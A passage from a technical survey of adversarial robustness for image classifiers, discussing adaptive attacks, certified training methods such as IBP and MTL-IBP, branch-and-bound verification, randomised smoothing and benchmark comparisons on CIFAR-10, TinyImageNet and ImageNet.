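AutoAttack runs in the same way on every network, whereas an adaptive attack targets one particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and restricted only by the perturbation set. The paper also recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, each attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, although the network is robust on none of them.

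Designers of defences took up this advice. Almost none tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although their designers had already tested almost all of them against adaptive attacks. For most of these defences, the new attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model, which means the defence had added no robustness.

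Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded, so even the point with the highest loss could be correctly classified. One of the defences replaces the ReLUs with a function that keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then change which values are kept, which makes the gradient useless. In some cases of this kind, they found that attacks using only the network's scores or decisions worked better than gradient attacks.

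The thirteen defences were selected to illustrate different strategies rather than at random, so the results don't show that every published defence fails. But the defences were selected before the attacks, and the paper reports the result for each one. The paper concludes more broadly that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen. Programs that assemble attack ensembles automatically don't contradict this, because they choose among known attacks without analysing the defence.

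Plain adversarial training has held up much better. Croce and Hein describe it as one of the few approaches that no one had yet defeated. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that combined it with other techniques were less robust than adversarial training alone. Years of failed attacks are good evidence that PGD training produces real robustness, but they don't limit what a better attack could do. Kaulen and colleagues warned in 2026 that networks trained this way may be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

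### Certifying one input

Verification tries to settle the question for one input at a time. Because the methods differ so much in computing time, researchers run the fastest ones first:

1. Compute the margin bounds with IBP. If all are positive, the input is proven robust.
2. If not, compute tighter bounds with a linear relaxation such as CROWN or CROWN-IBP.
3. If those fail too, run an attack. A misclassified point refutes robustness.
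4. If the attack also fails, run branch and bound until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or until time runs out.

De Palma used this procedure with a limit of 600 seconds per image. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds. Each input ends up proven, refuted or undecided. Certified accuracy counts only proven inputs that the network also classifies correctly, so a longer time limit can raise it but never lower it.

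On Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP alone proved 0.62% of the test images robust, CROWN-IBP proved 23.31%, and branch and bound raised the total to 64.41%. The network misclassified 21.18% without any perturbation, and attacks found adversarial examples for another 11.13%. The remaining 3.28% are undecided.

Switching to another verifier of the same kind would make little difference. Mao and colleagues compared two branch-and-bound verifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that their results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. However, the two verifiers work on the same principle, so they may well leave the same images undecided.

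The long time limit matters if a system needs a certificate as soon as an input arrives. IBP takes about two forward passes and could run on every input, but a wait of up to 1,000 seconds rules out branch and bound for most uses. IBP certifies 54.22% of the images for an IBP-trained network, compared with 0.62% for an MTL-IBP-trained network. The MTL-IBP-trained network would thus be nearly useless for immediate certificates, despite its higher reported certified accuracy.

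### Branch and bound on the small network

Branch and bound divides the perturbation set into cases, usually by the sign of one ReLU's input. Within each case, that ReLU is either on or off, so it needs no relaxation and the bound gets tighter. The algorithm stops splitting cases whose bound is positive and splits the others again. The lowest bound over all the cases holds for the whole perturbation set.

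Take the two-ReLU network at $c = 2.5$, where the true worst margin is 0.7. IBP gives −1.1 and the linear relaxation gives −0.2, so both fail. Branch and bound then needs two splits:

| Case | Largest possible sum of outputs | Margin bound | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 2.7 | −0.2 | Split on the first ReLU |
| First ReLU off | 1.8 | 0.7 | Closed |
| First ReLU on | 2.7 | −0.2 | Split on the second ReLU |
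| Both on | 1.6 | 0.9 | Closed |
| First on, second off | 1.8 | 0.7 | Closed |

When the first ReLU is off, only the second contributes. The upper side of its triangle never rises above 1.8, so the linear bound is enough to settle this case. When the first ReLU is on, the linear bound does not improve, because at the corner $(0.8, 1)$ the first ReLU outputs 1.8 while the triangle still allows the second to output 0.9. After the second split, nothing is left to relax. The sum is $2x_1$, at most 1.6, if both ReLUs are on, and $x_1 + x_2$, at most 1.8, if only the first is on.

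The lowest bound among the closed cases is 0.7, which is positive, so the input is proven robust. The network attains this margin at $(0.8, 1)$, so the bound is exact.

At $c = 1.7$ the same procedure finds a counterexample. In the case where the first ReLU is off, the bound is −0.1, and the relaxation reaches it at $(0.8, -1)$. The network's actual margin there is also −0.1, so the point is misclassified. PGD finds a misclassified point from only 49% of random starts.

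If time had run out after the first split at $c = 2.5$, one case with a bound of −0.2 would have remained open. The result would have been "undecided", even though the network is robust at this input.

### Why adversarially trained networks run out of time

Two splits were enough because the linear bound fell only 0.2 below zero and there were only two unstable ReLUs. The work grows very quickly with more unstable ReLUs. Suppose a network contains 90 separate copies of this pair, each with its own two inputs, and its margin is the sum of the 90 margins at $c = 2.5$. The true worst margin is $90 \times 0.7 = 63$, so the network is robust, but the linear bound is $90 \times (-0.2) = -18$.

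Working through one copy divides a case into three and raises the bound by 0.9 or 1.1. The algorithm must therefore work through at least 17 copies along every path before it can close a case, which produces at least $3^{17}$ cases, or about 129 million. At 10,000 cases per second, that would take more than three and a half hours. A program could avoid this here by solving each copy separately, since the copies don't interact, but the neurons in a trained network share their inputs and feed into each other.

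Adversarial training does not train the network to have tight bounds, so verification starts with a bound far below zero and many unstable ReLUs. Certified training raises the starting bound and reduces the number of unstable ReLUs. In Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, between 1.53% and 3.42% of the neurons were unstable over the perturbation set, few enough for branch and bound to finish on most images.

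De Palma ran his verifier on an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. AutoAttack left 73.26% of the test images correctly classified, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500. For most images, we have neither a proof nor a counterexample. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the verifier proved robustness for 17.4% of 500 images with the adversarially trained network and 32.6% of the same images with a certified network. So verification can sometimes work on adversarially trained networks, at least when the radius is very small. De Palma also found that looser initial bounds on the neurons worked better for verifying these networks on the two larger datasets, possibly because they take less time to compute and leave more of the time limit for splitting.

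### What a certificate covers

On a test set the true class is known, so a verifier can check that the network predicts it throughout the perturbation set. A new input has no label, so the verifier can only check whether the network's prediction stays the same throughout the set, and that prediction may be wrong.

Suppose the small network has $c = 12$ and its input is the point $(3, 0)$, whose true class is the second. IBP shows that the ReLU outputs sum to at most 10 within radius 1, so the first class's score stays at least 2 above the second's. This is a valid certificate that the network predicts the same wrong class everywhere in the square. A network that ignores its input would get a certificate of constant prediction for every image.

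Test-set certificates cover the $\varepsilon$-ball around a clean image, but a system under attack receives the altered image and has to verify the ball around that. If verification succeeds and the attacker moved the image by no more than $\varepsilon$, the original image lies inside the verified ball, so the attack has not changed the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the original image.

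A verifier can fail to certify an altered image even if it certified the clean one. At $c = 2.5$, the small network is robust at $(-0.2, 0)$ with radius 1. If an attacker sends $(0.8, 1)$ instead, the network still classifies it correctly, with a margin of 0.7. But the ball of radius 1 around this point includes $(1.8, 2)$, where the margin is $2.5 - 3.8 = -1.3$, so no sound verifier can certify the received input. Every altered image can be certified only if the network is robust at radius $2\varepsilon$ around the clean one. Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ therefore measures how often the network withstands an attack, not how often a system could issue a certificate while under attack.

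A certificate also covers only the perturbation set it specifies. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2/255 includes brightening the whole image by up to 2/255 but not by 10/255, and excludes most rotations and any sticker that covers part of the scene. Robustness inside the ball may not carry over to such changes. When Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of image corruption, neither adversarial nor certified training helped against changes in brightness.

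Attacks on certified defences exploit this limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues as one that breaks such defences. The attack makes changes that are larger than $\varepsilon$ but hard to see, such as smooth shifts of colour, and searches for an altered image that the network misclassifies but that has its own valid certificate. This doesn't disprove any certificate, but it would mislead a user who took the certificate as a sign that the image was genuine or the answer correct.

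### Rounding errors

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the nearest representable number to $10^8 + 1$ is $10^8$, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Two graphics cards that add the same terms in different orders can therefore compute slightly different logits from the same weights and image.

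Rounding errors can invalidate a certificate. If the exact worst margin is only 0.000001, rounding in the deployed network may push the computed margin below zero, so that the network has an adversarial example even though the verifier's proof was correct. The verifier also rounds, and may compute a slightly positive bound when the exact one is slightly negative.

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The bounds then hold for the network in exact arithmetic. They aren't guaranteed to hold for the network people use, which also runs in rounded arithmetic, on hardware and software that may order the operations differently. Someone could build a sum like the one above into the weights, so that a neuron outputs 0 on one machine and 1 on another.

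How serious the problem is depends on where the network comes from. In a network trained in good faith, rounding usually changes the logits very little, so it should matter only when the proven margin is close to zero. An error of one part in a million would not endanger the small network's margin of 0.7. Requiring each bound to exceed a small positive threshold would remove most of the risk. But a threshold doesn't protect against a supplier who deliberately designs the weights to magnify rounding errors. A user with a network from an untrusted source would need a verifier that models the deployed system's arithmetic, which takes much more computation.

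### From a test set to new images

Certified accuracy is a statement about particular test images. A claim about future images needs a statistical argument as well. If a verifier proves a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn images, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole population is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 64.4% of 10,000 images this is ±0.9 percentage points. With only 500 images it would be ±4.2 points.

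The same calculation applied to accuracy under attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy instead of a lower one. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network classified 67.69% of test images correctly under attack. After allowing for sampling error, its robust accuracy over the population is between about 63.5% and 68.6%. For De Palma's adversarially trained network, the range is from less than 1% to about 74%. The true value is probably near the top of that range, given how well such networks have withstood attacks, but nobody has proved it.

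These intervals assume that the images are a random sample, but the first images in a dataset may not be. De Palma's certified network for reduced ImageNet had certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on all 50,000. If the 500 were a random sample, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and a gap of 8.4 points would almost never occur. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 64.4% on the first 500 images and 64.60% on the full test set, so the order seems harmless there.

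The intervals also assume that the test images played no part in choosing the network, whereas researchers in this field generally tune on the images they later report. Kaulen and colleagues note that the grid search in *CTBENCH* took up to 250 evaluations. Suppose someone trains 250 networks with settings fixed in advance and picks the best on 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then guarantees with 95% confidence that none of the 250 measured accuracies is off by more than

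$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 250/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 points. The actual bias is probably smaller, because networks with similar settings tend to succeed and fail on the same images. A fresh test set would avoid the question.

Even a perfect estimate applies only to images from the same distribution, so the network may do worse on photographs from a different camera. The estimate also assumes random sampling, which fails if an attacker can choose which images to attack and concentrate on the 35.6% without a certificate.

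### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate, one that is itself probabilistic. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed its standard form in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Moving the original image slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a large majority can't disappear at once. If the leading class wins with probability at least $p > ½$, the answer stays the same for every change of Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length less than

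$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

No one can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound for it from the noisy copies. If all $n$ copies get the same answer, the bound is $\delta^{1/n}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. In that case, with $\delta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, 100 copies give a radius of 0.38 and 100,000 give 0.95, so a thousand times as much computation increases the radius by a factor of only 2.5.

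The probability of error refers to this sampling, not to the fraction of perturbations that succeed. With probability at least 99.9%, the estimate is valid and no perturbation within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Over 10,000 images, we should expect up to ten invalid certificates, whereas a deterministic verifier issues none, apart from rounding errors. The smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote and not to the underlying network, so each prediction needs many forward passes.

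In return, smoothing needs no bounds on individual neurons and works with a network of any size or design. It works best for $\ell_2$ perturbations, which interval bounds handle poorly. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, it does worse than certified training. On CIFAR-10, covering the $\ell_\infty$ ball takes an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.43 at 2/255 and 1.74 at 8/255. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify the smaller radius but not the larger one. More noise increases the largest radius it can certify but makes the images harder to classify. In results quoted by Mao and colleagues, a recent smoothing method with $\sigma = 0.25$ certified 48.79% of images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.5 increased the share certified at 8/255 to 14.57%, still well below the 35.41% of MTL-IBP, and lowered clean accuracy from 73.61% to 39.86%.

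## Measured comparisons

Most published accuracies can't be compared directly, because the networks differ in size, training data and length of training. The most informative experiments train the same architecture with both certified and adversarial training. In recent work that architecture is nearly always CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network that Shi and colleagues used.

### One architecture, trained both ways

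The PGD and MTL-IBP rows in the table below come from Mao and colleagues, who tuned every method in the same software. The teacher and student rows come from De Palma. The teacher is a CNN-7 trained with 10-step PGD, and the student is the CC-Dist network trained partly to imitate it.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images |
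| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| | Teacher (PGD) | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2%* |
| | Student (CC-Dist) | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4%* |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |
| | Teacher (PGD) | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4%* |
| | Student (CC-Dist) | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6%* |
| Reduced ImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher (PGD) | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0%* |
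| | Student (CC-Dist) | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6%* |

Percentages marked * are for the first 500 test images only. All others are for the full test set, which is why the TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy can be higher than its accuracy under attack.

The attack is AutoAttack except in the MTL-IBP rows, where Mao and colleagues combined PGD with the verifier's search for counterexamples. They found this combination slightly stronger on certified networks.

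On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's accuracy is about ten points lower than PGD training's on clean images and five points lower under attack, but a verifier can prove the MTL-IBP network robust on 64% of the test images. Ordinary training of the same network reaches 91.27% clean accuracy, so PGD training loses less than three points and MTL-IBP more than twelve. CC-Dist narrows the gap, with its student 6.7 points below its teacher on clean images and 2.6 points below under attack.

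The student's true robust accuracy must lie between about 64% and 71%. The teacher is more robust than the student only if AutoAttack finds nearly all of the teacher's vulnerable images. This is likely for plain PGD training but unproven.

### How close to zero the adversarial networks are

Mao and colleagues tried to certify only ten images for each adversarially trained network, evidently because a full run would take too long. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 7,241 test images survive the attack, and spending 1,000 seconds on each would take 84 days.

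But ten images are weak evidence, because a verifier that could prove a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten in a random sample about 6% of the time. De Palma's test on 500 images is large enough to confirm the result for CIFAR-10, where his verifier proved 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, however, it proved 17.4%. At that rate, a verifier would fail on all ten images about 15% of the time, so the two TinyImageNet results are compatible. The larger sample gives the more reliable estimate, although the networks and verifiers were not identical.

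The small radius can't be the only reason for this exception. The radius was also 1/255 on reduced ImageNet, and there the verifier did not prove the adversarially trained network robust on any of the 500 images.

### Where a certificate proves the certified network better

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues kept 93.83% accuracy under attack, and their TAPS network had a certified accuracy of 93.95%. The first figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound, so the TAPS network is more robust on this test set, whatever attacks are found later. But the two bounds differ by only 12 images out of 10,000, and a network trained with EDAC, the more recent adversarial method, kept 95.02% accuracy under attack, more than any certified network in the comparison did. At radius 0.1, both adversarially trained networks kept about 99.0% under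 attack, against 98.6% for the best certified one.

### Radius 8/255 and the choice of baseline

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the most common benchmark for adversarial training, and the published comparisons there disagree. These are accuracies under attack:

| Source | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | PGD, 35.93% | MTL-IBP, 36.02% |
| Mao and colleagues | EDAC, 42.48% | MTL-IBP, 36.02% |
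| De Palma | PGD teacher, 41.62% | CC-Dist, 36.80% |
| Melis and colleagues | Teacher, 41.99% | AD-CERT, 36.69% |
| De Palma and colleagues | 10-step PGD, 40.14% | IBP, 29.43% |
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues | 10-step attack, 30.2% | Shi and colleagues' IBP, 32.5% |

All rows but the last use CNN-7. The PGD result in the first row looks too low, so that row alone is weak evidence that certified training doesn't reduce robustness at this radius. De Palma's teacher, also trained with plain PGD, had almost the same clean accuracy (78.16% against 78.71%) but did nearly six points better under attack. Mao and colleagues' own EDAC network did better still. It is unclear why their PGD network was less robust.

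A weak IBP baseline can also make adversarial training look better by comparison. In De Palma and colleagues' comparison, IBP is more than ten points behind PGD, but Mao and colleagues trained the same architecture with IBP and got 35.48% accuracy under attack. Using their better-tuned network would remove most of the gap.

At 8/255, certified training gives lower accuracy than adversarial training under attack and, by a wider margin, on clean images. Between the best network of each kind in the table, the gap is 5.7 points under attack and 23.82 points on clean images, where EDAC (adversarial) reaches 78.95% and CC-Dist (certified) reaches 55.13%.

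In a separate experiment, Melis and colleagues list a "PGD teacher" at 8/255 with 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack. Both numbers are identical to those for Mao and colleagues' EDAC network, so the teacher is probably that network under another name. This result shouldn't count as independent evidence that PGD training reaches 42.48%.

### An earlier comparison on other networks

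De Bartolomeis and colleagues used AutoAttack with extra restarts to compare adversarial training with four certified methods. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers. At radius 2/255, its accuracy under attack was 62.2% after adversarial training and 57.3% after COAP, the best certified method at that radius. At 4/255, it was 49.4% after adversarial training and 41.5% after the best certified method, Shi and colleagues' version of IBP. The best certified method was more accurate under attack than adversarial training only at 8/255.

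On TinyImageNet, adversarial training was up to 20 points more accurate under attack than certified training. On MNIST, it was less accurate at every $\ell_\infty$ radius tested. Shi and colleagues' IBP was ahead by 0.4 points at radius 0.1 and by 21.7 points at radius 0.4, where its accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 67.9% for adversarial training. For $\ell_2$ perturbations on MNIST, adversarial training was clearly more accurate at radii of 0.75 and above.

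De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained each method on the schedule its developers had recommended. On CIFAR-10, they used 150 epochs for adversarial training, 60 for COAP, 160 for Shi and colleagues' IBP, and 2,000 each for the original IBP and CROWN-IBP. The optimisers also differed. De Palma and colleagues criticise these inconsistencies, which make it hard to tell how much of each gap comes from the loss itself.

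The network and its training recipe can matter more than the choice between certified and adversarial training. At 2/255, adversarial training gave 62.2% accuracy under attack on the residual network and about 73% on CNN-7. This difference of more than ten points is twice the gap between adversarial training and COAP on the residual network.

### Larger radii

De Palma and colleagues removed the difference in schedules. They trained CNN-7 for 160 epochs with every method, raised the radius gradually over the first 80, and repeated each run five times. These are mean accuracies under AutoAttack:

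| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| 5-step PGD | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

IBP doesn't use attacks during training, yet it has the highest accuracy under attack in the two middle columns. Its lead over 10-step PGD is smaller than the variation between runs at 16/255, but at 24/255 the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The result at 24/255 also doesn't depend on how strong AutoAttack is, because interval bounds alone certify 16.56% of the test images for the IBP networks, more than the 15.14% that the PGD networks classify correctly under attack.

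The practical value of this lead is doubtful. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that gives the same answer to every image has a robust accuracy of 10%. At 24/255, the best method here beats that by less than seven points.

The advantage also depends on the task and the network. On CIFAR-100, both versions of PGD did better than IBP, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes. They also tried PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network standard in work on one-step adversarial training. Its IBP loss at the start of training was more than $10^{10}$ times as large as CNN-7's, and pure IBP training could not be applied directly with the usual 30-epoch schedule. Combining a bound with a one-step attack still worked on this network, and on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 it beat 5-step PGD in less training time. On a five-layer network, the combined loss Exp-IBP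 also matched 10-step PGD at that radius.

### Curves instead of single points

Every certified method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, but papers usually report one setting per method. Suppose one method reaches 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy, and another reaches 78% and 64%. Neither is better on both measures, but the first might have been with a slightly different setting.

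Kaulen and colleagues compared trade-off curves, or Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network trained with that method is better on one of the two accuracies and at least as good on the other. To find the fronts, they automatically searched over the learning rate, the length of the warm-up, the training radius, the coefficients of the loss and several other settings. They trained 300 CNN-7 networks for each method and benchmark, scored them with fast incomplete verifiers, and ran a complete verifier on only the most promising.

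The next table shows the effect on two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, and two newer ones. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy in percent, first as Mao and colleagues reported them, then for a comparable point on Kaulen and colleagues' front.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 → 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 → 51.0 / 35.4 | 26.8 / 19.8 → 32.1 / 21.6 |
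| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 → 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 → 52.5 / 34.4 | 28.4 / 22.1 → 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 → 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 → 56.1 / 34.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 → 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 → 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 → 54.2 / 35.3 | 36.0 / 27.7 → 39.8 / 30.7 |

Mao and colleagues had already tuned these methods by grid search, but several of the results still left much room for improvement. On TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP had looked far better than SABR, SABR improved by 11.5 points in clean accuracy and 6.5 in certified accuracy. On the new fronts, SABR is the better choice for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. The same holds to a lesser extent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

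Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP remain competitive when properly tuned. The table fully supports this only at 8/255, where all four methods produce some of the best trade-offs. At 2/255, the IBP network is still 8.5 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy and more than ten points behind in clean accuracy. CROWN-IBP has come much closer but is still behind on both measures. On MNIST at 0.3, a tuned IBP network reached 94.00% certified accuracy, as good as any newer method. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on that benchmark.

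Part of the improvement in the older methods came from the clean-loss term that Shi and colleagues had dropped from the original IBP recipe. In the new search, its weight was among the most influential settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, and the best networks were often trained with more of it, for longer, than earlier ones. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the coefficient that balances attack and bound mattered most consistently, but the training and attack radii also had large effects. Published comparisons had usually left such settings at standard values.

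### Little progress at 8/255

Shi and colleagues' IBP network had a certified accuracy of 34.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 2021. AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy for a ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' 2026 comparison, at 35.84%. Five years of new losses therefore added less than a point to certified accuracy, although clean accuracy rose from 48.94% to 53.69%. The newer losses gained far more at 2/255, where AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 65.08% and Mao and colleagues' IBP network, also certified by branch and bound, has 55.99%.

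Kaulen and colleagues want future work to concentrate on large radii for this reason. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at these radii, because networks with a built-in limit on their Lipschitz constant do better. SortNet, one such network, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255 and slightly higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT. Its advantage is confined to that benchmark. It certifies 56.94% at 2/255, about the same as IBP, and 18.18% on TinyImageNet, less than a tuned IBP network.

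### Scores inflated by tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test images, as earlier papers had, so that the results would be comparable. They call this clearly problematic, and measured its effect by repeating the CIFAR-10 search with 20% of the training images held out for tuning. The fronts tuned on the test images were better than those tuned on the held-out images throughout at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255.

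They conclude that previous evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, but its size is less certain, because if the networks in the second search trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, some of the drop would come from having less data. Either way, differences of a few tenths of a point between published methods, such as AD-CERT's average gain of 0.37 points over earlier work, are weak evidence that one method is better when the researchers have tuned on the same images they use to report results.

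### The time spent on verification

These comparisons take a great deal of computing, much of it used on a small minority of images. For Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255, the 328 undecided images alone take 91 hours at 1,000 seconds each, and they add nothing to the certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues tested whether such long limits are necessary. On CIFAR-10, they cut the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 and got the same fronts. At 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, although they describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Cutting the number of training runs harmed the results more, because the search was still finding better networks towards the end.

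A short time limit is therefore usually enough to compare methods. Kaulen and colleagues go further and argue that research should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising certified accuracy with ever longer time limits. That would also let groups without large computing clusters take part.

### The best results in 2026

This table collects the highest certified accuracies from the work discussed here, along with the highest accuracy under attack of any adversarially trained CNN-7.

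| Dataset and radius | Best certified, ReLU network | Certified, SortNet | Best under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% (AD-CERT) | 98.14% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.00% (IBP) | 93.40% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% (AD-CERT) | 56.94% | 73.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% (AD-CERT) | 40.39% | 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.67% (MTL-IBP) | 18.18% | 34.17% |
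| Reduced ImageNet, 1/255 | 14.12% (CC-Dist) | – | 25.34% |

The IBP result at 0.3 and the MTL-IBP result on TinyImageNet come from Kaulen and colleagues' search. Their TinyImageNet figure is 2.5 points above the 28.19% that Melis and colleagues present as the state of the art for AD-CERT. No one has run the same kind of search for AD-CERT, so the comparison is weak evidence about which loss is better.

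Choosing the certified network over the adversarially trained one lowers robust accuracy by at most the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack minus the certified network's certified accuracy. This limit is 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (with SortNet), 3.5 on TinyImageNet, 8.2 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 11.2 on reduced ImageNet. It does not include the loss in clean accuracy, which is often larger.

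### Larger networks and more data

The gap looks very different on the public leaderboard RobustBench, because its entries may use networks of any size and additional training images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a much larger network than CNN-7 and adding synthetic images from a generative model to the training data. Comparing this with SortNet's 40.39% suggests that requiring a certificate reduces robustness by about 34 points.

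But the best adversarially trained CNN-7 has only 42.48%. More than 31 of those 34 points therefore separate two adversarially trained networks that differ in size, data and training recipe. The leaderboard figure is a fair guide to the accuracy someone can get if they don't need a proof, but comparing against it greatly overstates how much the certified loss lowers accuracy.

Certified training can't simply use the same resources. Interval bounds loosen with depth, as seen in the enormous initial loss on PreActResNet18, and verification takes longer on larger networks. Extra width is easier to use. Kaulen and colleagues found that a wider CNN-7 gave very good trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but more than half of the best SABR networks still had the standard width. The experiment used a 300-second limit, which may have favoured the smaller networks. De Palma notes that generated images also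 improve Lipschitz networks, so certified accuracies obtained with such images aren't comparable with the figures in the table either.

Reduced ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, is the largest dataset in these comparisons. Gowal and colleagues certified 6.13% of its test images at 1/255 in 2018, and CC-Dist certifies 14.12%. The CC-Dist networks average 18.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, so some of the shortfall in certified accuracy may come from the verifier. In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues left full-size ImageNet out of their comparison because certified training with relaxations did not scale to it. RobustBench ranks adversarially trained networks on full-size ImageNet at 4/255.
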